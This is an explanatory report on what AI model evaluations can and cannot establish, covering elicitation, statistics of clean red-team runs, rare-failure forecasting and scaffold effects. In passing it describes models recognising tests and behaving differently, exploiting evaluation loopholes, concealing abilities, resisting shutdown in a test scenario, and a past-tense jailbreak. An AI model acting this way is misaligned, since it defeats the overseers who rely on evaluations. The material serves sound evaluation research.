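# What AI model evaluations cannot establish: factors outside the model, an immature evaluation ecosystem, and over-trust in results

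## What a model evaluation tests and what people conclude from it

A model evaluation is a test that developers, governments or outside researchers run on an AI model to learn what it can do, how it tends to behave, or how much it would help somebody who meant harm. Companies that build the most capable models run such tests before release and use the results to help decide whether to release a model, who gets access to it and what safeguards to add. In 2025, several companies added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026*). Testers do not let novices build actual weapons, so they use tasks that resemble parts of the work and infer from the results what novices outside the test could do with a model's help.

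### Kinds of evaluation

Five terms for tests come up constantly.

- Benchmark: a fixed set of tasks with a standard way of scoring, which allows comparison between models. Example: several hundred graduate-level science questions with an answer key.
- Red-teaming: a deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave. Example: a tester rewrites a harmful request in the past tense and gets an answer where the original wording got a refusal.
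- Capability evaluation: a test of what a model can do. Example: an AI agent (a model that software lets act over many steps) starts with a foothold in a simulated company network and has to take over the rest.
- Propensity evaluation: a test of what a model tends to do when it has the choice. Example: an agent's working files show that an operator is about to shut it down, and also how to prevent that, and the testers record what the agent does.
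- Uplift study: a comparison of how well people do a task with a model and without it. Example: one group plans a laboratory procedure with a chatbot, another with web search only.

A single test can fit two of these labels, because "benchmark" and "red-teaming" refer to methods, while "capability" and "propensity" refer to what the tester wants to know.

Capability, what a model can do, is easy to confuse with propensity, what it tends to do, but the distinction is important. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023) based their scheme in *Model evaluation for extreme risks* on it, though they used the term "alignment evaluation" for what others call "propensity evaluation". They thought propensity was harder to test. A model's statement that it does not mind being shut down is poor evidence of what it would do with a real opportunity to stay running. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026)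 points out that testers who have shown a system can do something still know little about when it would try.

Red-teaming and uplift studies also answer different questions, even when both concern the same dangerous subject. According to *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), red-team exercises usually stop as soon as harmful content appears, and reports on them rarely include a baseline for what a motivated person could manage with ordinary web search. A red team may therefore get a model to write out a dangerous protocol without learning whether anyone could follow it or find the same text through a search. An uplift study includes that baseline. Safety researchers mostly use "uplift" for gains in ability that might create risk, while researchers on human performance use it for any measurable gain. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids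 it as a primary term because it specifies neither a study's design nor the quantity the study estimates.

### The model and what surrounds it

Strictly speaking, a model is only the trained network. People use it as part of a system, which also includes instructions, tools, filters and a chat window. The system often includes a scaffold, or harness, which is software around the model that gives it tools or memory and splits up its work. A scaffold can be as simple as a link to a calculator. One model may be used in thousands of systems, and testers usually see only a handful of them. Shevlane and colleagues therefore recommended testing models both with and without such additions.

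A model does not show all its abilities at the first attempt. Testers try to bring them out through prompting, tools or further training, which is called elicitation. The fullest official description is in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. Testers following the guide would first look closely at two to five test items to see how the model handles them. They would then adjust prompts and settings on a larger share of the items, typically 70 to 80 per cent, and take the reported score from the rest, which they had held back. The guide warns that the score will understate the model's abilities if testers make too little effort, and overstate them if they fit that effort too closely to the test items.

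How much effort testers should put into drawing out a model's abilities, known as elicitation, depends on whose misuse they are testing for. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) explains that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires elicitation to match the abilities of likely misusers and the expected use of the model. A state agency that has obtained a model's weights can retrain it, while a lone amateur probably types requests into a chat window. To choose between them, the tester needs a threat model, which is a description of how a model could lead to harm, including who acts, with what, and against whom. "Criminals use a model to break into companies" is too vague to build a test from, but "A small group with ordinary hacking tools, already holding one employee's password, uses a model to reach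 a firm's payment system" is specific enough.

### From an imagined danger to a decision

There are six steps between a worry and a decision. Someone imagines a danger, and a test is chosen to represent it. Testers run the model under some set of conditions and get a score. Someone then interprets the score as a statement about the world, and a decision follows. A set of tests by AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, illustrates most of these steps.

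The danger here is a model that takes over a company's computers with little human help. Choosing a danger to test for is the first step of an evaluation, and testers can only choose dangers that somebody has thought of, so they leave out unknown threat models.

The stand-in is "The Last Ones", a simulated corporate network that an attacker takes over in 32 steps, by AISI's count. AISI made the network small and undefended, and the attacker starts with access already gained. Every test simplifies reality in similar ways. Shevlane and colleagues describe a manipulation test that Google DeepMind worked on, a game in which a model has to lead an unsuspecting person to say a chosen word. Whether the game measures manipulation is a question of construct validity, the match between a test and the property it is supposed to measure. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) describes one way this match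 can fail, in which a model recognises a benchmark and looks up its answer key, so the score partly reflects skill at web research. Scoring by machine also distorts testing, because it draws testers towards whatever a machine can easily score.

The result also depends on the conditions of the run. AISI gave the strongest models up to 100 million tokens (the fragments of words that models read and write) per attempt, and models kept completing more steps as the budget grew, across all the budgets it tried. A result therefore applies to a model with a certain budget, certain tools, and its safeguards switched on or off. The International Network notes that different hosting providers can serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Weak elicitation and missing tools or scaffolds can also affect the result. Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is probably being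 tested, may change the behaviour that the testers are trying to observe.

A score based on ten attempts is imprecise. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic, took over the whole simulated network in three of ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*. By May, AISI had tested a newer checkpoint, a later saved version of the same model, which succeeded in six of ten. The usual 95 per cent interval runs from about 7 to 65 per cent for three successes in ten and from about 26 to 88 per cent for six, so these two counts alone are weak evidence of a gain. AISI had further evidence, because the newer checkpoint also solved a second simulation, "Cooling Tower", that no model had completed before.

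People then use the score to draw a conclusion about the world. The claim that Mythos Preview "can sometimes take over a small, undefended network once it is inside" stays close to what was tested. The claim that it "can take over a company" also involves getting into the network and overcoming defenders and alarms, which the simulation did not test. AISI itself noted that the simulation lacked active defenders and security monitoring. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) applies to machine learning a school of measurement theory that treats validity as a property of how a score is interpreted, rather than of the test. The same score of six out of ten can therefore support the narrower claim without supporting the broader one. On this account, a researcher has to state the intended inference, identify what must be true for each part of it to hold, and gather evidence for those conditions.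 Doubt about any condition carries over to the conclusion. If a conclusion needs five independent conditions and each is 90 per cent likely to hold, the chance that all five hold is about 59 per cent.

Jo and Wilson (2025) argue in *AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* that treating a percentage of right answers as a measure of ability assumes a theory of what it means to be able to do the task. They also argue that reported performance can change considerably with the evaluator's assumptions.

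More of the difficulties discussed later arise from treating a score as a prediction of how a model will perform in use than from any other step. One is that outcomes also depend on the people and defences around the model. Another is emergence, the appearance of abilities or behaviours at larger scale or in combination, which weakens any inference from a small model to a large one or from one agent to many. Bengio and colleagues call the general gap between results before release and performance in the world the "evaluation gap". A null result, in which a test finds no sign of the danger it looked for, needs an extra check before anyone treats it as reassurance. A reporting template in *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) asks evaluators to state whether their test could have given strong evidence that the model has, or lacks, the capability in question.

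A case from biology illustrates the final step better than AISI's, because it shows a developer deciding about its own product. In a system card of September 2026 (a document published with a model to describe its testing), Anthropic judged that Mythos 5.1 could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. On that basis, it limited direct access to Mythos 5.1 to vetted users and released a sister model, Claude Fable 5.1, under biological safeguards it had used before. The judgment about rare experts was a conclusion that people at Anthropic drew from several tests, not a score. An outside review, MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, noted that the determination depended on human-intensive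 evaluations and that, as far as MCNAIR knew, the newest automated test for the higher danger level dated from a system card of May. Over-trust means placing more confidence in a result than its design and evidence support, and it does harm at this last step, when a decision relies on a stronger claim although the evidence supports only a weaker one.

There is less written guidance on interpreting evaluation results than on running evaluations. The International Network's guide covers objectives, protocols and settings in detail but leaves the interpretation of results out of scope. *The Evaluation Differential* finds a matching gap in system cards, which report observed behaviour and safety conclusions but seldom explain how one supports the other. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) proposes that evaluators write out this reasoning by naming the actors and system boundaries they assumed, explaining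 how measured performance connects to real consequences, and marking where that connection is uncertain.

### The list of 2023

Most of these difficulties had been described by May 2023, when Shevlane and colleagues from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities and institutes proposed a plan for testing models for extreme risks, meaning harm on the order of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. Evaluation results would feed into risk assessments, which would inform or even bind decisions about training, release and security. Their strict rule of thumb was to treat a model as highly dangerous if its capabilities would be enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that somebody misuses it or that it uses them to cause harm unprompted. The rule lets evaluators make the first judgement from capability results, before anyone has shown how the model tends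 to behave.

In the section on limits, the authors say there are five limitations but number six. The first is factors outside the AI system. A model might use other models that do not exist yet as tools, or society might prove less resilient to powerful AI than people had assumed. The second is unknown threat models. Nobody can foresee every route to disaster, especially with a highly capable model that could find creative routes of its own.

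The third entry, difficult-to-identify properties, includes capability overhang and deceptive alignment. Capability overhang is an ability that a model has but researchers have not noticed. GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, had existed for many months before researchers showed that it did significantly better when prompted to write out its intermediate reasoning. In deceptive alignment, a model that can tell it is being evaluated deliberately behaves well during the evaluation. The fourth entry, emergence, limits what developers can learn from testing small models before training a large one, which the paper recommends. Some abilities appear only at greater scale, and others get worse as models grow and then improve, so the trend among small models can be the opposite of what happens in larger ones. The last two entries are the immaturity of the evaluation ecosystem (the tests, evaluators,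 standards, access arrangements and rules through which evaluation happens) and "overtrust", the risk that faith in results gives developers a false sense of security and leads them to release dangerous models.

The authors concluded from this that evaluation is necessary but not sufficient, and that it must be combined with other ways of finding risks and with an organisation that takes safety seriously throughout. They also expected evaluation to continue after release, because users find applications and prompts that no tester had tried.

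The support for the six entries is uneven. The GPT-3 episode was a real event, and there was published work to cite for emergence. The entries on future tools and fragile societies were plausible conjecture, and those on the ecosystem and overtrust get one sentence each, with no real case. The problems also differ in what would fix them. Better elicitation can shrink a capability overhang, but no test of a model can include tools that another company will release next year.

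Some of it is also out of date. In 2023, the argument for deceptive alignment was theoretical. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues reported that models more commonly distinguished test settings from real use and exploited loopholes in evaluations. These abilities are a good part of what such deception would require. Since 2023, governments have also founded testing institutes and, in November 2024, the International Network that links them. Even so, when the American standards agency NIST opened a draft guide for comment in January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* described consistent practices for valid and reproducible evaluation as "only beginning to emerge".

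## What a clean result can and cannot show

Many tests for dangerous abilities find no sign of danger. For example, the model fails to write a working exploit, or refuses all of several hundred harmful requests. How reassuring that is depends on what the testers wanted to know. A failed exploit is evidence about whether a model can do something harmful at all, while a run of refusals is evidence about how often it will do so once people use it.

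### Why failures do not set a ceiling

One genuine success proves that a model can do a task at least some of the time, but a failure leaves open whether another prompt, a better tool or more training would have led to success. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that tests establish lower bounds on capability but not upper bounds. Developers know that they must guard against whatever a model did in testing, but not how much further its abilities go, because nobody has a principled way to check whether elicitation brought out everything. In the paper's main example, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5 per cent of one class of software flaw in a benchmark, and 71 per cent after other researchers wrote better software to run it in. A model that is partly competent at each part of a dangerous task might also learn the rest from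 material it reads while working.

Lower bounds also need some care, because it is unclear how far an ability shown in one setting carries over to another, as Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge.

They make an exception to their argument for misuse, where testers' failures do carry information. A criminal can use only the abilities he manages to bring out of a model, so if testers are better at this than he is and still fail, their failure shows a limit on what he could do. Testers can gain an advantage by fine-tuning the model for the dangerous task or by using a version that has had no safety training. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, likewise recommends testing models without safeguards that suppress their abilities.

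This advantage is plausible against an amateur but mostly disappears against a state agency that has stolen the model's weights, since the agency can fine-tune too, and its skill and budget are secret. Barnett and Thiergart think that evaluations in 2024 very probably fell short of the standard, because they elicited abilities poorly or missed routes to harm. The exception also does not cover a model that acts on its own, because the model is not limited by a human misuser's skill and might use abilities that no tester managed to bring out.

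How well testers elicit a model's abilities can partly be measured, and Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) found a way to do so in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*. They took models that could write code or solve mathematics problems and trained them to answer like a much weaker model unless the prompt contained a password, so they knew how strong the hidden ability was. They then fine-tuned the locked models without the password and measured how much of the ability came back.

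Training usually recovered most of the model's ability. On tasks with long answers, one good demonstration was often enough, while multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Demonstrations of one kind of problem also helped recover ability on other kinds. When the researchers had only weak demonstrations but could recognise a good answer, training the model by reward still recovered most of the ability, provided the demonstrations were not too weak. But when they trained the model only to copy demonstrations that were often wrong, it stayed below its real level, however many they used.

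A failure after serious fine-tuning is fairly good evidence that a model can't do a task if people can show it what a good answer looks like, as with exploiting a known type of software flaw. It is much weaker evidence about abilities that exceed those of the people supplying the demonstrations. The locked models may also be imperfect stand-ins for real concealment, because the researchers added the locks themselves with a modest amount of training. According to *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), the hidden abilities of such models are easy to recover, and newer test models withstand both prompting and further training better.

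No amount of effort can fully establish that a model lacks a capability. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* acknowledges that there will always be some way to improve a model's performance, and leaves open how much elicitation is enough. Testers can still state how much effort they made before reporting a failure. Reporting that a model failed after two specialists spent three weeks fine-tuning it rules out much more than reporting only that it failed.

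### Zero failures in n trials

Frequency is easier to handle, because there is a standard calculation for it. Suppose that testers send a model n harmful requests and it refuses them all. The observed harm rate is zero, but the true rate may not be. If the true rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of a clean run is (1 − p)^n. The upper limit of the 95 per cent confidence interval is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5 per cent of the time:

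(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand set out this "rule of three" for medical readers in 1983. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995), Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues stated the rule for series of more than 30 patients and urged surgeons to remember it whenever they read of an operation with no complications so far.

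AdvBench, a widely used benchmark, has 520 harmful prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers to any of them, its true rate of harmful answers to such prompts could still be as high as 0.57 per cent. At that rate, a million similar requests would produce about 5,700 harmful answers.

The 5,700 is an upper limit rather than a forecast, and the true number could be anything below it, including zero. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that choosing the upper bound to be conservative may backfire when it is used in later decisions. They recommend combining the clean run with whatever else is known about the risk. For an AI model, that might be its predecessor's record on the same requests.

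### How far a clean run should move belief

The rule of three gives a range of possible rates, but a decision-maker may instead want to know how much a clean result should raise their confidence that a model is safe. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates this with a likelihood ratio. Kaur works at APIsec Research Labs, the research arm of a security vendor, which stands to gain if customers think skilled attack testing is worth more than a fixed list of prompts. However, the algebra is simple enough to check by hand.

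Take two hypotheses. Under one, the model is unsafe and produces harm at rate p_u. Under the other, it is acceptably safe and produces harm at a lower rate, p_s. A clean run of n prompts has probability (1 − p_u)^n if the model is unsafe and (1 − p_s)^n if it is safe. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio for a clean run:

[(1 − p_u)/(1 − p_s)]^n

Multiplying the earlier odds that the model is unsafe by this ratio gives the new odds. A ratio of 0.1 cuts the odds tenfold, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged. In her main examples, Kaur sets the safe rate at half the unsafe rate. If the unsafe rate is 1 per cent, 458 clean prompts bring the ratio down to 0.1, so someone who started at even odds should put the chance that the model is unsafe at about 9 per cent. If the unsafe rate is 0.1 per cent, 520 clean prompts bring the ratio down to only 0.77, and the same person should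 put the chance at about 44 per cent.

| Harm rate of the unsafe model | Chance that it passes 520 prompts cleanly | Likelihood ratio from 520 clean prompts | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 458 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 46,049 |
| 0.001% | 99.5% | 0.997 | 460,514 |

Clean runs are therefore strong evidence about common harms but almost none about rare ones. For harms with a rate of about one in 70,000 or lower, even 100,000 clean prompts would not cut the odds by more than half. Kaur does not claim that any particular weapons category is that rare, because nobody has good figures, but she thinks developers who suspect it should look for other kinds of evidence rather than add more prompts.

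Her "tenfold shift toward safety" assumes that the safe rate is half the unsafe one, so it favours a harm rate of 0.5 per cent over one of 1 per cent. A rate of 0.5 per cent still means 5,000 harmful answers in a million requests. If "safe" instead means a rate of zero, a tenfold shift away from a 1 per cent rate takes only 230 clean prompts. But for a harm rate of 0.1 per cent, 520 clean prompts still give a ratio no better than 0.59, where a tenfold shift would be 0.1. The exact number of prompts therefore depends on what "safe" means, but rare harms need more prompts than common ones under either assumption.

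She also finds that, if an unsafe model gives harmful answers 1 per cent of the time, a clean run of 520 answers carries 1.4 times as much evidence as a run with one harmful answer. Both results count in the model's favour, because an unsafe model would produce about five harmful answers in such a run. At a rate of 0.1 per cent, one harmful answer points toward danger and carries 1.7 times the weight of a clean run. One reproducible example nearly settles the separate question of whether the model can produce the harmful output at all, but a clean run provides almost no evidence about it.

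The amount of evidence needed depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Kaur considers a regulator who starts from even odds and judges releasing an unsafe model to be a hundred times as bad as an unnecessary delay. This regulator needs a ratio of 0.01, which requires 915 clean prompts at a harm rate of 1 per cent, 9,204 at 0.1 per cent and 92,097 at 0.01 per cent.

Testers can get stronger evidence by using a more discriminating test as well as by adding prompts. The formula also works for a whole red-teaming campaign, with p_u and p_s replaced by the chances that the campaign breaks an unsafe model and a safe one. Suppose these chances are 90 and 10 per cent. If the campaign fails, the ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one ninth. On Kaur's figures, it would take about 4,400 benchmark prompts to match that at a harm rate of 0.1 per cent. Now suppose the campaign breaks 90 per cent of unsafe models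 but also 85 per cent of safe ones. Five failed campaigns of this kind in a row are weaker evidence of safety than one failed campaign of the first kind. A high attack success rate therefore does not prove that a test is good, since an attack that breaks every model cannot distinguish safe models from unsafe ones.

Kaur invented these percentages to show how the calculation behaves. To get real ones, testers need to run their procedure on a positive control, a model known to have the dangerous ability, and record how often the procedure detects it. The password-locked models of Greenblatt and colleagues are such controls. Testers also need to know how often the procedure flags an acceptable model, which is harder to establish. Kaur says laboratories routinely build suitable reference models but almost never publish the detection rate.

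### When the assumptions fail

This arithmetic assumes that the trials are independent, that the test inputs resemble the inputs the model receives in use, and that the model behaves in use as it did in the test.

Prompts are often not independent, because benchmark writers produce many of them from a few templates. If a model refuses one version of a request, it will probably refuse the next, so 520 such prompts carry less information than 520 independent ones. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each family of prompts and ρ is the correlation within it. With families of ten and a correlation of 0.1, the 520 prompts carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound roughly doubles, to 1.1 per cent. The correction is approximate, but the error it corrects always makes a clean run look better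 than it is. Red-teaming has a similar problem. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, each adapted to the last reply, has run one trial, and counting it as a hundred greatly overstates the evidence.

Developers do not always make clear in their reports what they counted. Anthropic's 2023 model card for Claude 2 reported that 4 of 328 prompts had led to a response worse than a standard refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but the card did not give the number of bad responses. Kaur could calculate a range for the share of troublesome prompts, from 0.33 to 3.09 per cent, but could not calculate the share of bad responses, which is what matters to users.

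If the test inputs differ from those in use, the bound applies only to inputs like the ones tested. In principle, a model could pass every test prompt and fail on nearly everything that users type. Kaur compared AdvBench and a similar benchmark, HarmBench, with 9,089 opening messages from real chatbot conversations, and found the benchmark prompts more than three times as similar to one another as to the real messages. Some difference is to be expected, because those conversations were mostly ordinary use and the benchmarks are supposed to resemble attacks. Whether they do is unknown, since she knows of no large public collection of real attack traffic to compare them with.

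Small changes in the wording of a request can greatly change how likely a model is to give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had a chatbot reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, without trying to trick the model being tested. The estimated chance of a harmful answer often varied by several orders of magnitude between wordings of the same request. When they asked Phi-4, a small open model, about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the chance was about one in a million with the original wording and 19 per cent with the worst rewording. A tester who tried only the original wording would almost certainly have seen no harmful answer.

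A model's behaviour can change between test and use because the developer updates the model or its filters, or because the model detects the test and acts differently. More prompts do not solve this problem. If a model behaves better under test, 100,000 clean answers only put an upper bound on its harm rate under test. A positive control may also mislead. If the reference model shows its ability every time but the model being examined holds back, testers will overestimate their procedure's sensitivity.

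### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Even a test that meets all three assumptions is tiny compared with actual use. Evaluation sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of prompts, while people send deployed models billions of queries a day. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, tried to narrow this gap in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* by getting more information out of each clean prompt.

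Their starting point is that a refused prompt is not necessarily safe. Models pick their words partly at random, so the same prompt can get a refusal on one attempt and a harmful answer on the next. Angell and colleagues later put 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, and its most likely answer was harmful for 1.6 per cent of them. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74 per cent of the requests got at least one harmful answer. For Phi-4, the share rose from 1 to 27 per cent.

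Jones and colleagues call the chance that a prompt produces the unwanted behaviour its elicitation probability. Two prompts may both test clean even though one has an elicitation probability of one in a thousand and the other one in a billion. Much of the danger in deployment comes from the few worst prompts, so the researchers studied how the highest elicitation probabilities grow with the number of prompts. They found that when the highest probability is written as a power of ten, its exponent shrinks toward zero by about the same factor each time the number of prompts increases tenfold.

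In an invented test of 1,000 prompts, the worst 1 per cent have an elicitation probability of at least 10^−6, and the worst 0.1 per cent have at least 10^−4. Making the prompts ten times rarer has therefore multiplied the exponent by two thirds, from −6 to −4. The forecast assumes this pattern continues, so two more tenfold steps take the exponent to about −2.7 and then −1.8. The worst prompt in 100,000 should then get a harmful answer about 1.7 per cent of the time, although the testers may never have seen a harmful answer. In practice, the researchers fit a line to the ten highest values in the test, so the forecast depends a good deal on which prompts the test happened to include.

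To check the method, the researchers generated up to 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, made forecasts from small samples and compared them with results from the remaining prompts. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86 per cent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all sample sizes and models, the figure was 72 per cent. The forecast was too low 34 per cent of the time, against 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a standard curve to all the prompts instead of the worst ones. That is encouraging for a safety tool, because underestimates are the more dangerous mistake. But a factor of ten either way is a wide margin, since a forecast of one in 1,000 would count as accurate if the truth were one in 100.

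Most of these checks also measured only the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, because sampling thousands of answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute. This misses every other way of giving the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, the researchers did sample answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku, and correctly predicted three times out of four whether the worst prompt would succeed more than half the time. Angell and colleagues reduced the number of samples needed. They altered a copy of the model so that it gave harmful answers more readily, sampled from the copy, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to give it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than sampling from the original, but it requires access to the model's weights, and they tried it only on small open models answering single questions.

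The forecasts of Jones and colleagues rely on one of the assumptions above, that prompts in use come from the same source as prompts in the test. Unlike real attackers, their simulated attackers did not learn from refusals. They also never checked a forecast for more than a thousand times as many prompts as the test used, because generating the millions or billions of prompts needed would have cost too much. They expect the trend to continue beyond that range, which is reasonable but untested.

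Work on still rarer events is at an early stage. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) tried to estimate probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, but only for single words from very small models. Some methods often found no input that triggered the event, so they returned an estimate of zero. Another tended to overestimate the probability. They suggest that the method that overestimates may be better for auditing catastrophic risk.

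## Tools, scaffolds and other models around the tested model

When a test of 520 prompts finds no failures, the result applies to the particular setup tested. Often that setup was a model on its own, reached through its developer's programming interface (API), with a short instruction and no tools. Many customers instead use a scaffold that connects the model to a search engine, a code editor or a company's files.

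### What a scaffold changes

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) compares a model answering a test question with the same model working inside an agent. The test question describes a situation in a few sentences and usually points out the morally important fact, which an agent may have to find among emails, chat messages and files. A multiple-choice test also offers only a few answers, whereas an agent can combine its tools in any order. The agent sees the result of each action before choosing the next, and its scaffold often gives it a memory and prompts it to plan.

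Predicting an agent's conduct from the bare model's answers means assuming that the differences between the two matter little. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young call this assumption "scaffold-generalization" and think it is probably false, though they concede that their evidence is preliminary. Some of that evidence concerns ability, such as an experiment they cite in which a simple scaffold raised a model's success at an arithmetic puzzle from about 7 per cent to as much as 74 per cent.

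Turning on web search can change a model's test results. In *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured*, Encarnación, Behzad and colleagues (2026) put 401 questions about bias and safety to OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Instant through the ChatGPT website and the API, with web search on and off. Accuracy differed by only 2 to 3 percentage points between the website and the API, but turning on search lowered it by up to 8 points. The model also often answered a question in one setting that it refused in another.

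A score therefore applies to a configuration of model, scaffold, tools and settings. *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a benchmark for agents, similarly defines safety as a property of a model working in a particular harness and environment.

### Six models and three scaffolds

*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) is one of the largest controlled studies of how scaffolds affect safety scores. Gringras published his hypotheses and analysis plan before collecting the data, then gave six models the same 2,617 test items directly and through three scaffolds. He collected 62,808 answers and analysed 60,112. Most of the dropped answers came from an older Gemini model that the provider had supplied instead of the intended one.

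The items came from four safety benchmarks. One tests for social bias, and another tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions. A third tests whether a model refuses harmful requests without refusing harmless ones. The last tests for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with whatever opinion the user seems to hold. A "safe" answer therefore means something different on each benchmark.

The scaffolds were simple versions of common designs:

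- ReAct: the model alternates between reasoning and using tools, in this case a calculator, a scratchpad and a text search of the prompt.
- Critic: a second copy of the model reviews the first answer for bias, falsehood and other faults, and the first copy may revise it once.
- Map-reduce: one call to the model splits the task into sub-questions, separate calls ("workers") answer one each, and a final call combines their answers with the original question in view.

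The table gives the share of safe answers with direct access, and the change in percentage points under each scaffold.

| Model | Direct access | ReAct | Critic | Map-reduce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 85.2% | −2.0 | −1.3 | −15.5 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70.2% | +1.0 | +0.6 | −15.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 73.4% | −0.8 | −3.9 | −6.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 72.9% | −2.8 | −3.9 | −6.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (without sycophancy) | 89.6% | −2.3 | −0.2 | +0.8 |
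| Llama 4 Maverick | 67.0% | +2.4 | +3.8 | +0.9 |
| All six | 75.9% | −0.8 | −0.8 | −7.3 |

Gringras decided before the study to treat two conditions as equivalent if their scores differed by less than 2 points. ReAct and the critic both met that standard, but map-reduce lowered the score by 7.3 points, or about one extra unsafe answer in every 14. The largest drop, from 83.5 to 64.2 per cent, was on the misconceptions benchmark, where "unsafe" just means false. On the refusal benchmark, map-reduce raised the score by 8.4 points.

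On the sycophancy benchmark, the average change under map-reduce was only 0.4 points, but individual models changed much more, and in opposite directions. Opus 4.6 resisted the user's opinion in 49.0 per cent of cases with direct access but 32.2 per cent under map-reduce, a fall of 16.8 points. On the same items, Llama 4 rose 18.8 points, from 11.0 to 29.8 per cent.

How each model split up the task may be part of the reason. When sub-questions repeated the user's politics, values or opinions, the final answer was sycophantic 75 per cent of the time, against 60 per cent otherwise. Opus repeated such details on half the items and Llama 4 on a quarter. But Gringras found this pattern by searching the data afterwards, and it does not fit every model. DeepSeek repeated the details most often, yet its resistance fell by only 4.2 points.

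### Why map-reduce lowered the scores

Three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice, but map-reduce left the answer options out of most workers' inputs. Gringras traced 150 map-reduce runs and found options in 75 of the original tasks, but in none of the first workers' inputs, three of the second workers' and five of the third workers'. Most workers were therefore answering an open question, and the final call had to match their answers to options the workers had not been given.

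In a separate experiment, he showed that question format alone can change scores. He put 220 questions to five models in both multiple-choice and open-ended form. Open-ended scores were 4.8 points higher on bias, 5.7 higher on misconceptions and 19.6 higher on sycophancy, but 9.2 points lower on a general knowledge test. GPT-5.2 was the least sycophantic model in the multiple-choice version and Opus 4.6 in the open-ended one. Some of these gaps may come from the marking, because a program marked the multiple-choice answers and a language model judged the open-ended ones.

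Gringras tested how much of the map-reduce loss came from the missing options by giving the options back to the workers on 200 of the bias and misconception items. Opus recovered 91 per cent of its loss, DeepSeek and Mistral about two thirds, GPT-5.2 40 per cent and Llama 4 none. The missing options therefore probably account for much of the loss in most models. The exact share is uncertain because he also told the workers to consider the options, and that instruction may have helped.

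Missing answer options are probably not the whole explanation. Open-ended bias questions also have no options, and models gave safe answers to 99.2 per cent of them. Yet map-reduce raised DeepSeek's share of biased choices from 2.7 to 28.9 per cent on bias questions where the passage did not settle the answer. Workers that saw only a sub-question may have lost other context they needed. Asking models to reason at length without splitting the task changed their scores by between −0.4 and +5.5 points, so longer reasoning was not the cause.

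A company that runs these benchmarks through the same map-reduce scaffold will see the same drop. The scaffold also changes the questions the models are answering, so the size of the drop doesn't measure how much less safe the scaffold made them.

### How far the small averages reassure

The results for ReAct and the critic count against the strongest claim about scaffolds, that they generally weaken a model's safety training. Neither scaffold's average fell by more than 0.8 points, and a general effect should have produced a larger drop. The choice of scaffold explained only 0.5 per cent of the variation in outcomes. The choice of benchmark explained 15.1 per cent, partly because some benchmarks are harder than others.

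There are three reasons not to take this as general reassurance. First, the averages hide large changes on particular kinds of question. With the critic, accuracy on bias questions whose passage contained the answer fell from 84.9 to 67.9 per cent. Second, the ReAct scaffold was much weaker than a commercial agent. It had no web access and used a tool in only about a quarter of its runs. Third, the benchmarks measured answers rather than actions, so they do not test Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's main worry.

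Gringras discloses a conflict of interest, as he built the testing software mainly with Opus 4.6, one of the models he tested. Without Opus's results, the map-reduce loss shrinks to 5.6 points but remains clear.

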